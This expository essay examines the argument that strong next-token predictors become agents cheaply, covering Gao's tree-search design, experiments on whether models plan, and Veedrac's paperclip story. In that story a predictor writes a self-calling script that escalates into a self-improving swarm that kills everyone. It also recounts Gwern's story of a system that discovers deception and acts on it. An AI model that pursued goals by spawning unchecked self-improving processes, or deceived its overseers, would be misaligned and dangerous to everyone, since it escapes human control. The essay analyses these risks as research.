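# The argument that agency comes cheap once next-token prediction is strong

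## What does the argument say, and who made it?

In the early 2020s, especially in 2022, several writers on artificial intelligence argued that a large language model, a program that predicts text, already contains most of what it takes to plan and act if it predicts human text well enough. If they were right, turning such a program into something that pursues goals would take little more than a few worked examples and a short piece of ordinary code. Forecasters care about the claim because it implies that capable autonomous systems would arrive soon after good text predictors. People who work on AI safety care because a laboratory that intends to build only a predictor may have built most of an agent anyway.

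### The terms

Next-token prediction means training a model to assign high probability to each next token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, given the text before it. The training program takes a stretch of real text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, of which a large model has billions) to make that token slightly more probable. The model's score, called the loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of one quarter gives a loss of 2 bits and a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit. To write new text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats.

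A base model is a language model that has had only this training. Most chat systems the public uses have also gone through post-training, which consists of fine-tuning on demonstrations of good answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success.

An exemplar is a worked example placed in the prompt, which is the text a model has to continue. If a prompt contains three English sentences, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the most likely continuation is the fourth sentence's French translation. Researchers call this few-shot learning, and GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in 2020, became known for how much it could do this way. *A postmortem of my predictions about GPT-3 from 21 March 2019* explains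 that few-shot learning had usually involved training a model further on the few new examples, or using "meta-learning", which prepares a model in advance to adapt quickly. GPT-3 uses the examples as part of its prompt, without any change to its parameters.

A language model only produces text. A loop is a program that runs the model's output as an action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Suppose the prompt asks for a library's opening hours and the model continues with a search command. The loop runs the search, pastes the results under the command and lets the model continue until it writes something the loop recognises as a final answer. The scaffold is all the code around the model (the loop, the tools, the memory, the parsing and error handling). An agent is a system that chooses actions in light of their results so as to reach a goal over many steps. By this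 definition, the model and its loop can together be an agent even if the model alone is not.

GPT-3 did not look like an agent, for good reasons. *Building AGI Using Language Models*, a blog post by Leo Gao (17 August 2020), began by granting that GPT-3 had no memory of past interactions and could not follow goals. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, posted on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous Veedrac (2 April 2022), gives a longer list. The predictor in that essay has no wants, because its training never rewarded it for gathering resources or getting better at its job. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can do perhaps ten seconds' worth of human thinking before it must produce something. It learned from both fact and fiction and has no reason to prefer acting on the real world. It does not know what day it is or whom it works for, and it relies on a collection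 of special-purpose tricks rather than general reasoning. Such a predictor answers a question and stops, and a person has to read the answer and act on it for anything to happen in the world, which is roughly what people mean when they call something a tool.

### The five premises

The argument against this view has no canonical statement. Put together from its various authors, it runs like this.

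1. A predictor with low enough loss must model how people pursue goals. People write for purposes, and much of what they write describes other people with purposes, so a model that has no grip on what somebody is trying to do will misjudge what that person writes or does next. This premise faces a question of theory (why would predicting human text require modelling goals and plans?) and a question of fact (do models that learned to predict text actually plan?).

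2. A prompt can select that competence. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) supplied the main idea: exemplars often do not teach GPT-3 a task at all, and mainly serve to locate one among the tasks that it has already learned. The evidence was that prompts with no examples in them could do as well as the few-shot format, or better. The general name for this is elicitation, bringing out a competence the model already has as opposed to teaching it a new one. What remains open is what exactly the prompt brings out. It could be something that pursues a goal, or it could be prose of the kind that a goal-pursuer would write.

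3. A loop turns the competence into action. To test this, somebody has to work out what a few examples and a loop really add to a predictor, and what goes wrong once the model's own actions, mistakes included, become its input.

4. Little further work remains. Here there is a record to consult, because from 2023 many people did put simple loops around language models, and either working agents came out or they did not. The same premise depends on how much of a present-day agent's competence comes from pretraining and how much from later training.

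5. So capable agents follow soon after strong predictors. This is a forecast, and the calendar can judge it.

The first three premises are about what is possible, and the last two are about how much effort and time it takes. A reader can accept the first three without accepting the last two. A model might have the competence and a loop might express it, but the combination might still fail too often for anyone to trust it with an afternoon's work. Even if the first three premises are true, getting from there to a useful agent could take a weekend or ten years. The words "low enough" are also a weak point in the argument. If the loss at which a model must understand goals is lower than real training can reach, the first premise is true but irrelevant to any model we could train.

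### What "cheap" could mean

A good deal of the disagreement comes from people using "cheap" in three different senses.

"Cheap" may mean that agency takes little engineering, because the scaffold is short and a competent programmer could write it in a day. It may mean that agency takes little extra training, so that a base model, or something close to one, will do without long reinforcement learning on the tasks in question. Or it may mean that an agent needs no competence beyond prediction, because by the end of pretraining the model already has everything it uses to plan, check its work and recover from mistakes. This last claim is the boldest and most interesting because it is about where the ability comes from rather than how much work it takes to build an agent.

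A system can fit one of these senses without fitting the others. A ten-line loop around a model that spent months in reinforcement learning on software tasks needs little code but a lot of training, and its success is poor evidence that prediction alone had supplied the skill. The opposite case is a base model that has had no further training but behaves sensibly only inside thousands of lines of parsing and error handling. A model given a short round of fine-tuning is harder to classify. The boldest sense holds if the fine-tuning only gets the model to use a skill it already had, but fails if it teaches a missing skill, even if the amount of training is the same.

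Gao and Veedrac both allow for more than prompting a base model. Gao says in a footnote that if asking and giving examples aren't enough, one could fine-tune the model or steer it with a smaller one. Veedrac imagines a predictor whose developers have fine-tuned it, with most of its parameters held fixed, to be plausible, informative and honest.

### Gao's tree search

Gao's proposal came out in the summer of GPT-3, and it starts from the loss. There is a floor below which no model's loss can go, because a writer could nearly always have continued in more than one way. That floor is the Shannon entropy of natural language:

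H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

The sum is over all possible texts x, and P(x) is the true probability of each. A model's loss on the same texts equals H plus a gap that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The gap is zero only when the two match, and Gao argues that nobody could then tell the model's writing from a person's.

Gao pictures a language model closing the gap to the lowest achievable loss in a series of halvings. Learning which words tend to follow which (a Markov chain) closes half the gap. Grammar closes half of what is left, staying on topic across paragraphs half of the remainder, and logical consistency half again. Taken literally, these four steps leave one sixteenth of the original gap, which must include any gain from understanding the physical world and human behaviour. The fractions are illustrative; Gao did not measure them. They explain his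 hope that once a model has mastered grammar and basic coherence, it can lower the loss further only by modelling the world better. They also explain the worry he states, that the training objective puts far more weight on grammar and spelling than on fine differences of meaning, so improvements that matter for agency change the loss very little.

A footnote gives a way to estimate how small the improvement is. If it takes N samples of length L to find one impressive one, the model needs to improve by about log₂(N)/L bits per token before that quality becomes ordinary. Gao quotes the essayist Gwern's impression that GPT-3 needed about five tries, or even three, with a well-adjusted prompt. For a 500-token passage, five tries gives log₂(5)/500, which is less than 0.005 bits per token. By this estimate, the difference between a model that occasionally writes something sensible and one that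 usually does may be hard to see on a graph of training loss.

Assuming the language model contains a world model, Gao would access it by describing a sequence of events and asking what happens next. The answers will approximate what an average person would expect. He says this is still not an agent, because an agent needs a goal. His example goal is to get as many paperclips as possible, a reference to a well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips. The simplest design would ask the model which action yields the most paperclips. Gao rejects it because the model probably cannot take in everything that might happen well enough to give a sound answer in one go.

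He splits the question up instead. First the program describes the present situation and has the model continue a list of possible actions. The model thus proposes actions, which is the role of the policy function in reinforcement learning. Then the program describes a course of action and has the model predict the result, such as how many paperclips someone would have after going to eBay, sorting the paperclips by price and spending $100 on the first item. Here the model estimates value. With these two functions and a world model, one can run Monte Carlo Tree Search, the method that the Go program AlphaGo used. The search simulates many sequences of actions from the present state and rates each available first action by the results of the sequences that began with it. The program then takes the action with the best rating.

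The remaining parts also use text. The actions will be vague, such as "figure out the cheapest way to buy paperclips", so the program prompts the model to break them into smaller goals until they are concrete. The agent's memory is a passage of prose. The model adds a summary of each new observation to it and occasionally prunes it to make room. Some module converts screenshots or web pages into text, and the model translates its chosen action into code, shell commands or keypresses. Gao considers the details of input and output irrelevant to the argument, as long as there is some way to do each.

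The construction is clever. The goal of making paperclips is only a phrase in some prompts and a quantity that the search code maximises, so one could swap in staplers without changing the language model. But the method needs more from the scaffold, and uses more electricity, than the word "cheap" suggests. If the model proposes five actions at every step and the search looks four steps ahead, there are 780 imagined situations to consider before the first real action. Tree search visits only some of them, but each visit requires at least one call to a very large model. Gao also leaves aside the problem that the value estimates are roughly an average person's guesses, and a program that always picks the highest of many guesses will tend to pick ones that are too high.

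Gao says the biggest assumption in his plan, and the one "most likely to be wrong", is that larger models will develop better world models. He breaks it into two questions. The first is whether anyone will build models whose loss gets close enough to the entropy of text. He thinks this is most likely, since GPT-3 had shown that loss keeps falling as models grow. The second is how close they need to get, which nobody knows. He expected evidence as models reached 1 trillion, then 10 trillion, then 100 trillion parameters. GPT-3 itself was not good enough at world modelling, and he describes the plan as more of a thought experiment than something that would happen tomorrow. But he ends by suggesting that it might be the nearest thing to a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence that anyone would get, since there was now a concrete path with a "non-negligible chance of working".

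### Veedrac's paperclips

Gao sets out to build an agent. In Veedrac's essay nobody does, and an agent turns up regardless.

The essay takes the form of a story. A developer has built the predictor with all the reassuring limitations described above, although its intuition is a standard deviation or two better than any human's has ever been. The developer has discussed it with people in the AI alignment community and begun to win some of them over. One day the developer needs a lot of paperclips by the next day and asks the model for the best way to get them. The first output is a suggestion to buy them online, with the names of two shops. The developer asks for a better way, and the next output is a shell script, a short program run from a computer's command line.

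The script is only a few lines long. It defines a command that calls the model and an opening for every prompt, which states that the text is part of a script for getting the most paperclips by tomorrow and that the model can be queried recursively. It then prompts the model for a list of ideas, one per line. For each idea, it prompts a new instance, with no memory of the first, for code that would carry the idea out, and runs whatever code comes back.

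Veedrac argues that a predictor with no goals would write such a script because it is a good answer to the question. The model had to recognise that current language models can turn simple ideas into simple programs, that the person asking plausibly had such a model to hand, and that the helpful adviser whose words it was producing would know this too. It did not have to want paperclips, want to become an agent, or have any plan reaching past the end of its reply. It had no information about how it was being run. It made up a realistic command for the script to call it with, and only the first line of the prompt hinted that a language model was involved. Training had made the model good at continuing more or less random texts, which put unusually good answers within reach, including some that nobody had in mind. The tiger in the title stands for how good the answers are, which is where Veedrac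 locates the danger, and agents are the means by which good answers take effect. In a reply to a reader, Veedrac says that agenthood is a way to actualise power "rather than a source of it".

The developer does not run the script, and Veedrac considers what would have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed, because small wrong assumptions in generated code add up. (The full script printed in the essay would have gone wrong at once, because a variable name is missing a letter and the ideas would never reach the second query.) It might have placed many annoying orders with online shops. Or an instance of the model, told in its prompt that it was part of a larger effort, might have identified the poor coordination and proposed improvements, such as measuring the time left, keeping a database of results and shutting down duplicates. From there the story escalates to a swarm of programs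 that improves itself in pursuit of paperclips and kills everyone. The organisation develops entirely in prompts that produce more prompts, and the model's own ability does not change.

Veedrac calls even the initial script an agent, because it has a stated goal and a small routine for pursuing it. The script doesn't meet the stricter definition, on which an agent chooses its actions in light of their results, because it acts on its ideas without checking what happened. Feedback appears only later, when a generated program starts to record what its own offshoots have done. Adding feedback from the start would take only a few more lines, so this doesn't weaken Veedrac's case much, but the script has no feedback loop without them.

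On this account, banning the script would not help much. If the developer forbids the model to call itself, the next-best answer is to give another model the same instructions. Veedrac credits the underlying thought to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an older essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. In the essay, a person wishes for their mother to be as far as possible from the centre of a burning building, and Yudkowsky points out that a nuclear explosion would achieve this. Yudkowsky had in mind a powerful search over possible futures, whereas Veedrac's predictor does no such search when it answers. The only searching happened in training, and it happens again only if somebody runs the script.

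Readers on LessWrong objected on several points. The objection most relevant to agency was that planning and doing are not separate stages. One has to think while carrying out a plan as well as while drawing it up, so it is misleading to place the intelligence in the plan and treat "agency" as merely executing it. The same reader granted that an all-knowing adviser and an all-knowing agent differ by one line of code, but denied that this limiting case tells us much about realistic systems. Veedrac replied that the script does not plan everything in advance. The model produces each action when the program calls it, and the essay is about exactly this ability to produce a good next action given what has happened so far. That seems a fair answer as far as it goes, but the argument then depends on whether a predictor is in fact good at next actions when the history is long, messy and full of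 its own earlier errors, and we can't establish that from a story.

Another reader argued that a GPT does have a memory of sorts, since it can write notes into its own prompt and read them back. Veedrac was more sceptical, because the model would have to actually do this, not just be able to, and almost nothing in its training text encourages the habit. The essay's argument doesn't depend on the habit, because the script handles memory. A third reader could not see how a model with no conception of itself would come to think about its role in a larger agent. Veedrac replied, in a condensed version of the first two premises, that the prompt supplies this information. If the prompt describes a system of recursive calls working towards a goal, a model that continues it competently has to represent, to some degree, how such a system would decide, whether or not it "believes" the description.

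Yudkowsky doubted the first premise, at least for the more ambitious kinds of competence. Veedrac quotes him as saying it was not clear to him that a GPT-5 (then hypothetical), trained on human text and then on human judgments of its output, would ever find the deep patterns behind science and engineering. In his account, humans learned these patterns by handling physical things, from flint axes to Lego, and their writing contains only a projection of them. Veedrac had built the example with this in mind, so that the model would need only short steps of inference. This answers his doubt for the example, but less well for the apocalypse at the end of the story, which requires generated programs to coordinate, repair themselves and outwit the world.

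### How much each of them claims

Gao makes the rather modest claim that if bigger models bring much better world models, a particular design might give a "proto-AGI". Veedrac takes the strong predictor as given and concludes that every sufficiently good model ends in lethal agents "no matter what they start out as". Neither text is backed by an experiment. One reader said that Veedrac's essay read more like a story than an argument, which is hard to dispute for the part about the self-improving swarm. The part about the script is more tightly argued and does not depend on the ending.

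Gwern's scenario requires less human involvement than Veedrac's, in which someone has to ask for paperclips and then run the code. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a discussion from after the release of ChatGPT, recalls Gwern's short story about Clippy, in which a neutral GPT-like system discovers agency and deception in its training data and acts on them though no supervisor told it to.

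The research papers claimed much less. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (January 2022) gave models such as GPT-3 and Codex (OpenAI's model for code) everyday high-level tasks and asked for step-by-step plans, with one worked example in the prompt and no additional training. The researchers scored each plan on how much of it matched a human-written plan in the same order, and on whether the environment could execute it. The plans were often sensible, but they were inadequate when fed directly into an embodied environment, one in which a simulated body has to carry out the steps. The researchers improved the results by adding a second language model to translate the plans into steps the environment could execute. The paper supports only part of the full argument, because the method needed some extra engineering and because planning a household chore well is much easier than pursuing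 a goal when unexpected things happen.

Later in 2022, Jacob Andreas argued in an academic paper that language models model the people behind the text. "Simulators", which the pseudonymous janus published on 2 September that year, discussed what sort of thing a prompted predictor is, and "ReAct" showed a working agent loop.

Neither Gao nor Veedrac gives dates. Gao uses parameter counts as markers, and Veedrac assumes from the first sentence that the machine already exists. The fifth premise is therefore more an inference that readers can draw from these texts than a thesis that either of them defends. Veedrac does touch on timelines once, complaining that people who worry about limited models rarely describe a specific failure, and that people who say a model must be more powerful before it is dangerous rarely say how much more.

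## Why would predicting human text require modelling goals and plans?

The case for the first premise starts from a fact about probability. Suppose the texts in a training set come from authors with different goals, and write g for a goal. Then the best possible prediction of the next word is

p(next | context) = Σ p(g | context) × p(next | context, g)

The sum is over all the goals an author might have. p(g | context) is the probability that the author has goal g, given the text so far, and p(next | context, g) is the probability that an author with that goal would write this word next. A predictor that gets p(next | context) right for every context behaves as if it guessed the author's goal, worked out what someone with that goal would write next, and averaged over its guesses.

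### Two kinds of traveller

On an invented travel forum, people describe how they got from London to Edinburgh. Half the writers want to save money and half are in a hurry. Early in their posts, 80% of the savers and 20% of the hurried writers mention looking up coach times. Each post ends with what the writer booked. Savers book the coach 90% of the time and otherwise fly, while hurried writers fly 90% of the time and otherwise book the coach.

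A predictor that ignores everything before the last word knows only that half of all posts end in a coach, so its loss there is 1 bit. If it also uses the early clue, a mention of coach times raises the probability that the writer is a saver from 0.5 to 0.8, and the probability of "coach" becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The average loss at that word falls to 0.83 bits. A second, equally strong clue in the same direction raises the probability of a saver to 0.94 and lowers the loss to 0.60 bits. A predictor that knew the goal for certain would still have a loss of 0.47 bits, since savers sometimes fly. Training pushes a model towards these lower losses even though nobody has labelled the posts with their writers' goals.

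In this example p(next | context, g) is a small table, but in real text it is more complicated. If a saver has just written that the coach was full, the next sentence depends on how else a person could get to Edinburgh cheaply. Predicting that sentence well requires some grasp of plans, that is, of which means serve which ends. This is much harder than telling savers from hurried people.

### What the equation leaves open

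The equation constrains the model's probabilities but not how the model computes them. A model that had only learned that "coach" early in a post goes with "coach" at the end would also give 0.74, without any concept of saving money. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes the same choice for a scene in a bar. We can assume either that the word "bar" makes certain words more likely much later on, or that each document has a hidden context, drawn first, that shifts all its word probabilities. The paper adopts the hidden context as a modelling choice. A hidden goal is likewise one way to describe the data, and the data don't require a model to use it.

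A model can predict text with fewer learned links if it represents people's goals. For example, people who want to save money bring sandwiches, complain about baggage fees and walk from the station. Given 1,000 phrases that suggest this goal, a model could learn the correlations between almost 500,000 pairs separately, or it could learn 1,000 links to a single internal variable that amounts to "wants to save money". Limited capacity favours the single variable, particularly when the model must handle combinations of phrases that were not in its training data. This makes it plausible, but does not prove, that text prediction leads models to represent goals.

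The argument also covers only goals that affect the text. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) defines a summary of the past as sufficient if the probabilities for the next token depend on nothing else, and any feature of the past that doesn't change those probabilities is irrelevant to the loss. If a nurse who cares about patients and a nurse who only wants to be paid write identical notes, a perfect predictor doesn't need to distinguish them.

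However, information that is enough to predict the next token may not be enough to predict later ones. In a detective novel, the murderer and an innocent guest may both say "good evening", and a reader who doesn't distinguish them can predict the next line well but will predict the last chapter badly. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) therefore uses a stricter notion, the belief state, which is a summary of the text so far that is enough to predict all the text that follows. Since training scores predictions at every position, a model has to distinguish the murderer from the guest by the time the difference affects the text.

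*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) makes this part of the argument precise. It writes the loss on a text as a sum with one term per position, where the minimum of each term is the entropy of the next token given everything before it. When the statistics of the source do not change with position, this minimum never rises as the context grows. A model whose loss is close to the minimum must therefore use earlier text wherever it is informative. If the training data mix several sources and each document comes from only one, the model has to infer which source a document comes from.

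The researchers tested this on small transformers (the type of network behind GPT), trained on artificial sources whose lowest achievable loss they could calculate exactly. For tosses of a biased coin, more context did not improve prediction. For a source that never produces two 1s in a row, one token of context gave all the improvement. For a source that puts only even-length runs of 1s between 0s, the gains from further context shrank exponentially. In each case, the transformers' loss converged on the calculated curve. The result holds for text like the training data, and these sources have hidden states but no purposes. It therefore gives good support to the claim that models learn to infer g from context, p(g | context), but leaves open how well they will predict what comes next given g, p(next | context, g), when g is a goal that takes thought to pursue.

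### Andreas's model of authors

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the hidden variable more structure. He borrows the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs B about the state of the world and desires D about how it should turn out, and forms an intention I on the basis of both. For a writer this is an intention to convey something. Text then comes about in three draws:

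(B, D) ~ p_agent

I ~ p_intention(· | B, D)

U ~ p_utterance(· | I)

The sign ~ means "drawn from", and U is the utterance, the only one of these variables that appears in the training data. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial versions of B, D and I from a context, and that these influence what the models write. His example is a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Few people believe this, so a model can't rely on examples of how such texts continue. It has to estimate what else someone with that belief would believe.

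Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article is a list of ten propositions by one author, with no mention of who wrote it. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles and had it write new ones. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. The network had learned that most individual articles don't contradict themselves, even though the encyclopedia as a whole does.

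A simple linear classifier could read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, which is probably close to the maximum possible. If the two sets of propositions are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is a whole proposition, one in 16 O-type authors will by chance draw their first five propositions from a single set, so even the best possible classifier would misjudge about 2% of all articles. Andreas also set the network's starting state to its average state on A-type articles. It then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time, and the remaining samples were O-type. So the network had something like a variable for the author that controlled its output. But these authors have only beliefs and no goals, and producing a list of propositions doesn't require a plan.

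Andreas draws on earlier experiments for evidence about models trained on real text. In 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, and found a single unit whose activity predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. Fixing the unit at an extreme value made the network write reviews with the corresponding sentiment. In another study, Andreas and colleagues changed a model's internal representation of a beaker from full to empty, and the model stopped producing instructions to pour it out.

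His evidence on desires comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, models answered truthfully about 38% of the time, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had deliberated carefully and wanted to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions, so the difference must come from the sort of author each prompt suggested. This is decent evidence that describing a goal changes what a model writes, but weaker evidence that the model pursues the goal, because a short factual answer involves little pursuit and 42% of answers were still wrong with the Professor Smith prompt.

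Chess is a cleaner example with real data. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict the next character in transcripts of 16 million online games. The transcripts contained the moves but not the players' ratings. Using the model's internal activity, a linear classifier identified whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. Accuracy was 69.3% using an untrained network with random parameters, so surface features of the transcripts reveal some of a player's skill, but training clearly made skill easier to detect.

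Karvonen then altered the model's estimate of skill directly. He took the difference between its average internal activity in strong games and in weak games, and added that difference to its activity during play. On boards that started with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. He suggests that the unaltered model predicted bad moves because the random ones looked like the work of bad players. The experiment shows a model inferring an unlabelled trait of an author and using it to choose what comes next, although the trait is skill rather than a goal, and nearly all chess players have the same goal. It also shows that a predictor can play worse than it is able to when the context suggests a poor player.

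Andreas cautioned that the experiments showed only narrow slices of belief and intention that are useful for particular tasks, and that the full state of a human agent would not fit into the few thousand tokens that models of the time could read. Standard planning algorithms branch and run for as long as the problem requires, while a network does a fixed amount of computation per token. Letting the model write out intermediate steps helps, but takes up space in the prompt. He concluded that robust autonomous decision-making requires ways of forming long-term memories, solving planning problems and reasoning about continuous perception and control. Models like those of 2022 lacked these abilities, and he expected that some of these abilities would need new modelling techniques. He thought text prediction could provide a starting point, in the form of a ready-made map from an agent's beliefs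 and aims to its words.

### Whether planning helps prediction

None of this shows that planning helps a predictor. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this directly, again in chess, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They started with Maia, a family of networks trained to predict human moves by imitation alone. They then added a tree search like the one Gao proposed for language models, with 50 simulated lines of play for each move.

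They predicted people's moves better with the search. In chess, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated 1100, from 52.4% to 52.9% for players rated 1500, and from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900. The gain grew with the players' strength, as one would expect if stronger players plan further ahead. In professional Go games, the share rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. So if the people being predicted plan, a predictor that plans too will have a lower loss, at least in board games.

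The gain in accuracy is awkwardly small. A single percentage point is easy to overlook, yet some of the settings that improved prediction also won more than 90% of games against the same network without search. The imitation networks had not made up the difference on their own. The strongest Maia had learned most of what can be predicted about good players but lacked much of their skill. According to Jacob and colleagues, it was rated hundreds of points below the players it imitated, except in very fast games, where people have little time to plan.

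### How low the loss must go

The same thing can happen in ordinary text, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose that one token in 1,000 depends on a plan, that there are two candidates for it, and that the right one has a probability of 90%. A model that can't follow the plan gives each candidate 50%. Its extra loss at that token is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

Spread over 1,000 tokens, this comes to about 0.0005 bits per token. The formula log₂(N)/L from *Building AGI Using Language Models*, with five tries at a 500-token passage, gives a figure roughly nine times as large, and even that would be hard to see on a graph. But the difference in behaviour is large. A task that needs ten such choices in a row would come out right 35% of the time at 90% accuracy per choice, and about once in a thousand attempts at 50%.

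A low average loss therefore doesn't establish that a model plans well, because the model could have achieved it through spelling, facts and style. Training could still teach planning, since the 0.53 bits all fall on one token, where the gradient is substantial, and a trillion tokens of text would contain a billion tokens like it. Whether a network learns to plan depends on how hard planning is to learn compared with the other remaining ways to reduce the loss. But the argument needs "strong" to mean strong on the tokens that depend on plans, which is a more demanding standard than a good average and one that the usual loss curve can't measure.

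Those tokens are also hard to learn from, because people mostly publish the results of their planning and leave out the search. A mathematician publishes the proof that worked without the failed attempts, and a chess transcript omits the lines a player considered and rejected. Tutorials, laboratory notebooks and forum threads where somebody debugs a program in public are exceptions, but they make up a small part of what people write. Finished work therefore gives a model many examples of what a search produced and few of how to conduct one. The model can learn to do an equivalent search internally, within its fixed amount of computation per token, or it can learn what results tend to look like. Both lower the loss, but the second is usually easier.

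### Yudkowsky's case that prediction is harder than writing

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, because the predictor does not see the steps that produced it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) responds to the view that a model of human text cannot exceed human intelligence. Its simplest example is a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer only has to pick two primes and multiply them, but the predictor has to factor the product, which is infeasible for large enough numbers. Pairs of a hash and its plaintext work the same way, since a hash is a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a text but very hard to reverse.

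Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the researchers observed, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A predictor must also anticipate which mistakes an author will make, which the author doesn't have to do. People spend hours or days on a text that GPT-4 must predict in perhaps 200 serial steps per word. Yudkowsky concludes that the task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if systems trained on it came to think as humans do.

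This seems right about the task. It is compatible with his earlier doubt, which Veedrac quoted, that a future GPT would ever find the deep patterns behind science and engineering, because a training objective can reward an ability that the model never learns. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on LessWrong similarly complained that the title makes a claim about what GPTs are, while the argument only concerns what their training rewards. The reviewer also thought the question was academic by 2024, because developers had by then added synthetic data and human feedback to the training.

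Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that human brains also work to reduce errors in predicting their senses. That task has no upper limit either, so having an unlimited task doesn't set GPTs apart from people. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same parallel with the brain. Kulveit focuses on how a system uses its limited resources. Predicting somebody's random slips would take a lot of resources and improve predictions very little. For systematic errors, the most efficient method is often to run through the process that produced them. A predictor with limited resources may therefore end up closer to an imitator than Yudkowsky allows.

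A commenter called titotal argued that a future GPT trained only on human chess games would learn to play like a human and lose badly to Stockfish. Another, Tom Shlomi, objected that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If transcripts named the winner first, a good enough predictor would have to find moves that lead to the stated result, and one could prompt it with a win. It would then be planning in order to predict, and in principle its play would not be limited to human skill. titotal still considered this pattern-matching on human games.

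In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran something close to titotal's experiment, though with small models and weak players. They trained models on online games between players below a fixed rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500 when the program almost always took the most probable move. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Choosing the most probable move works as a sort of majority vote, because weak players blunder in different ways and agree more often on good moves. The researchers also proved that ordinary sampling, which reproduces the blunders at their natural rate, cannot beat the best player in the data, as long as every player is equally likely to have made each move. They stress that the improvement comes only from removing errors, and that it gives no evidence of solutions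 beyond what a human expert could devise. Their transcripts put the result after the moves, so the experiment did not test Shlomi's version.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that a GPT would become much smarter than a human in the limit, but doubted that we can learn much from the limit. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program can win a third of its games without doing anything hard. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people, or does that thinking by predicting people. One could ask the model directly for the outcome of a news story, or have it predict a person reasoning step by step about that outcome. To the extent that the written-out reasoning gives better answers, the model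 is using steps it copied from people, and they work for the same reasons that they work for people. Christiano expected AI to transform the world well before the limit, which makes this a question for experiments. If he is right about the copied steps, a predictor will plan best when it can write its plan down.

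## Do models trained to predict text actually plan?

Someone writing the second line of a rhyming couplet can choose the last word first and write towards it, or start writing and look for a rhyme at the end of the line. Either method can produce the same line, so we can't tell from the couplet which one a language model used. To find out, researchers have to look at the activity inside the network, change it, and see how the text changes.

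### A rhyme chosen in advance

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines this question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise the line rather than plan it.

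To make the network's activity easier to interpret, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of parts of the first. The second network has 30 million internal units called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "rabbit" or an upcoming comparison.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, the model was likely to end on "green", even though it doesn't rhyme. This worked only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, so the ending had influenced the words leading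 up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One of the successes they print ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may stand for the animal as much as for the word. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tool missed some or the model doesn't always plan. The tool gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from that quarter.

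A more serious problem for the claim that prediction alone produces planning is that Haiku is not a base model, and its post-training may have contributed to the planning that researchers found in it.

### Planning in base models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activity at a single token while it completed a new couplet. Most models produced the rhyme they were steered toward about as often as they had produced the correct one without interference. The exceptions were models that rhymed poorly anyway, such as the base version of Gemma3 1B.

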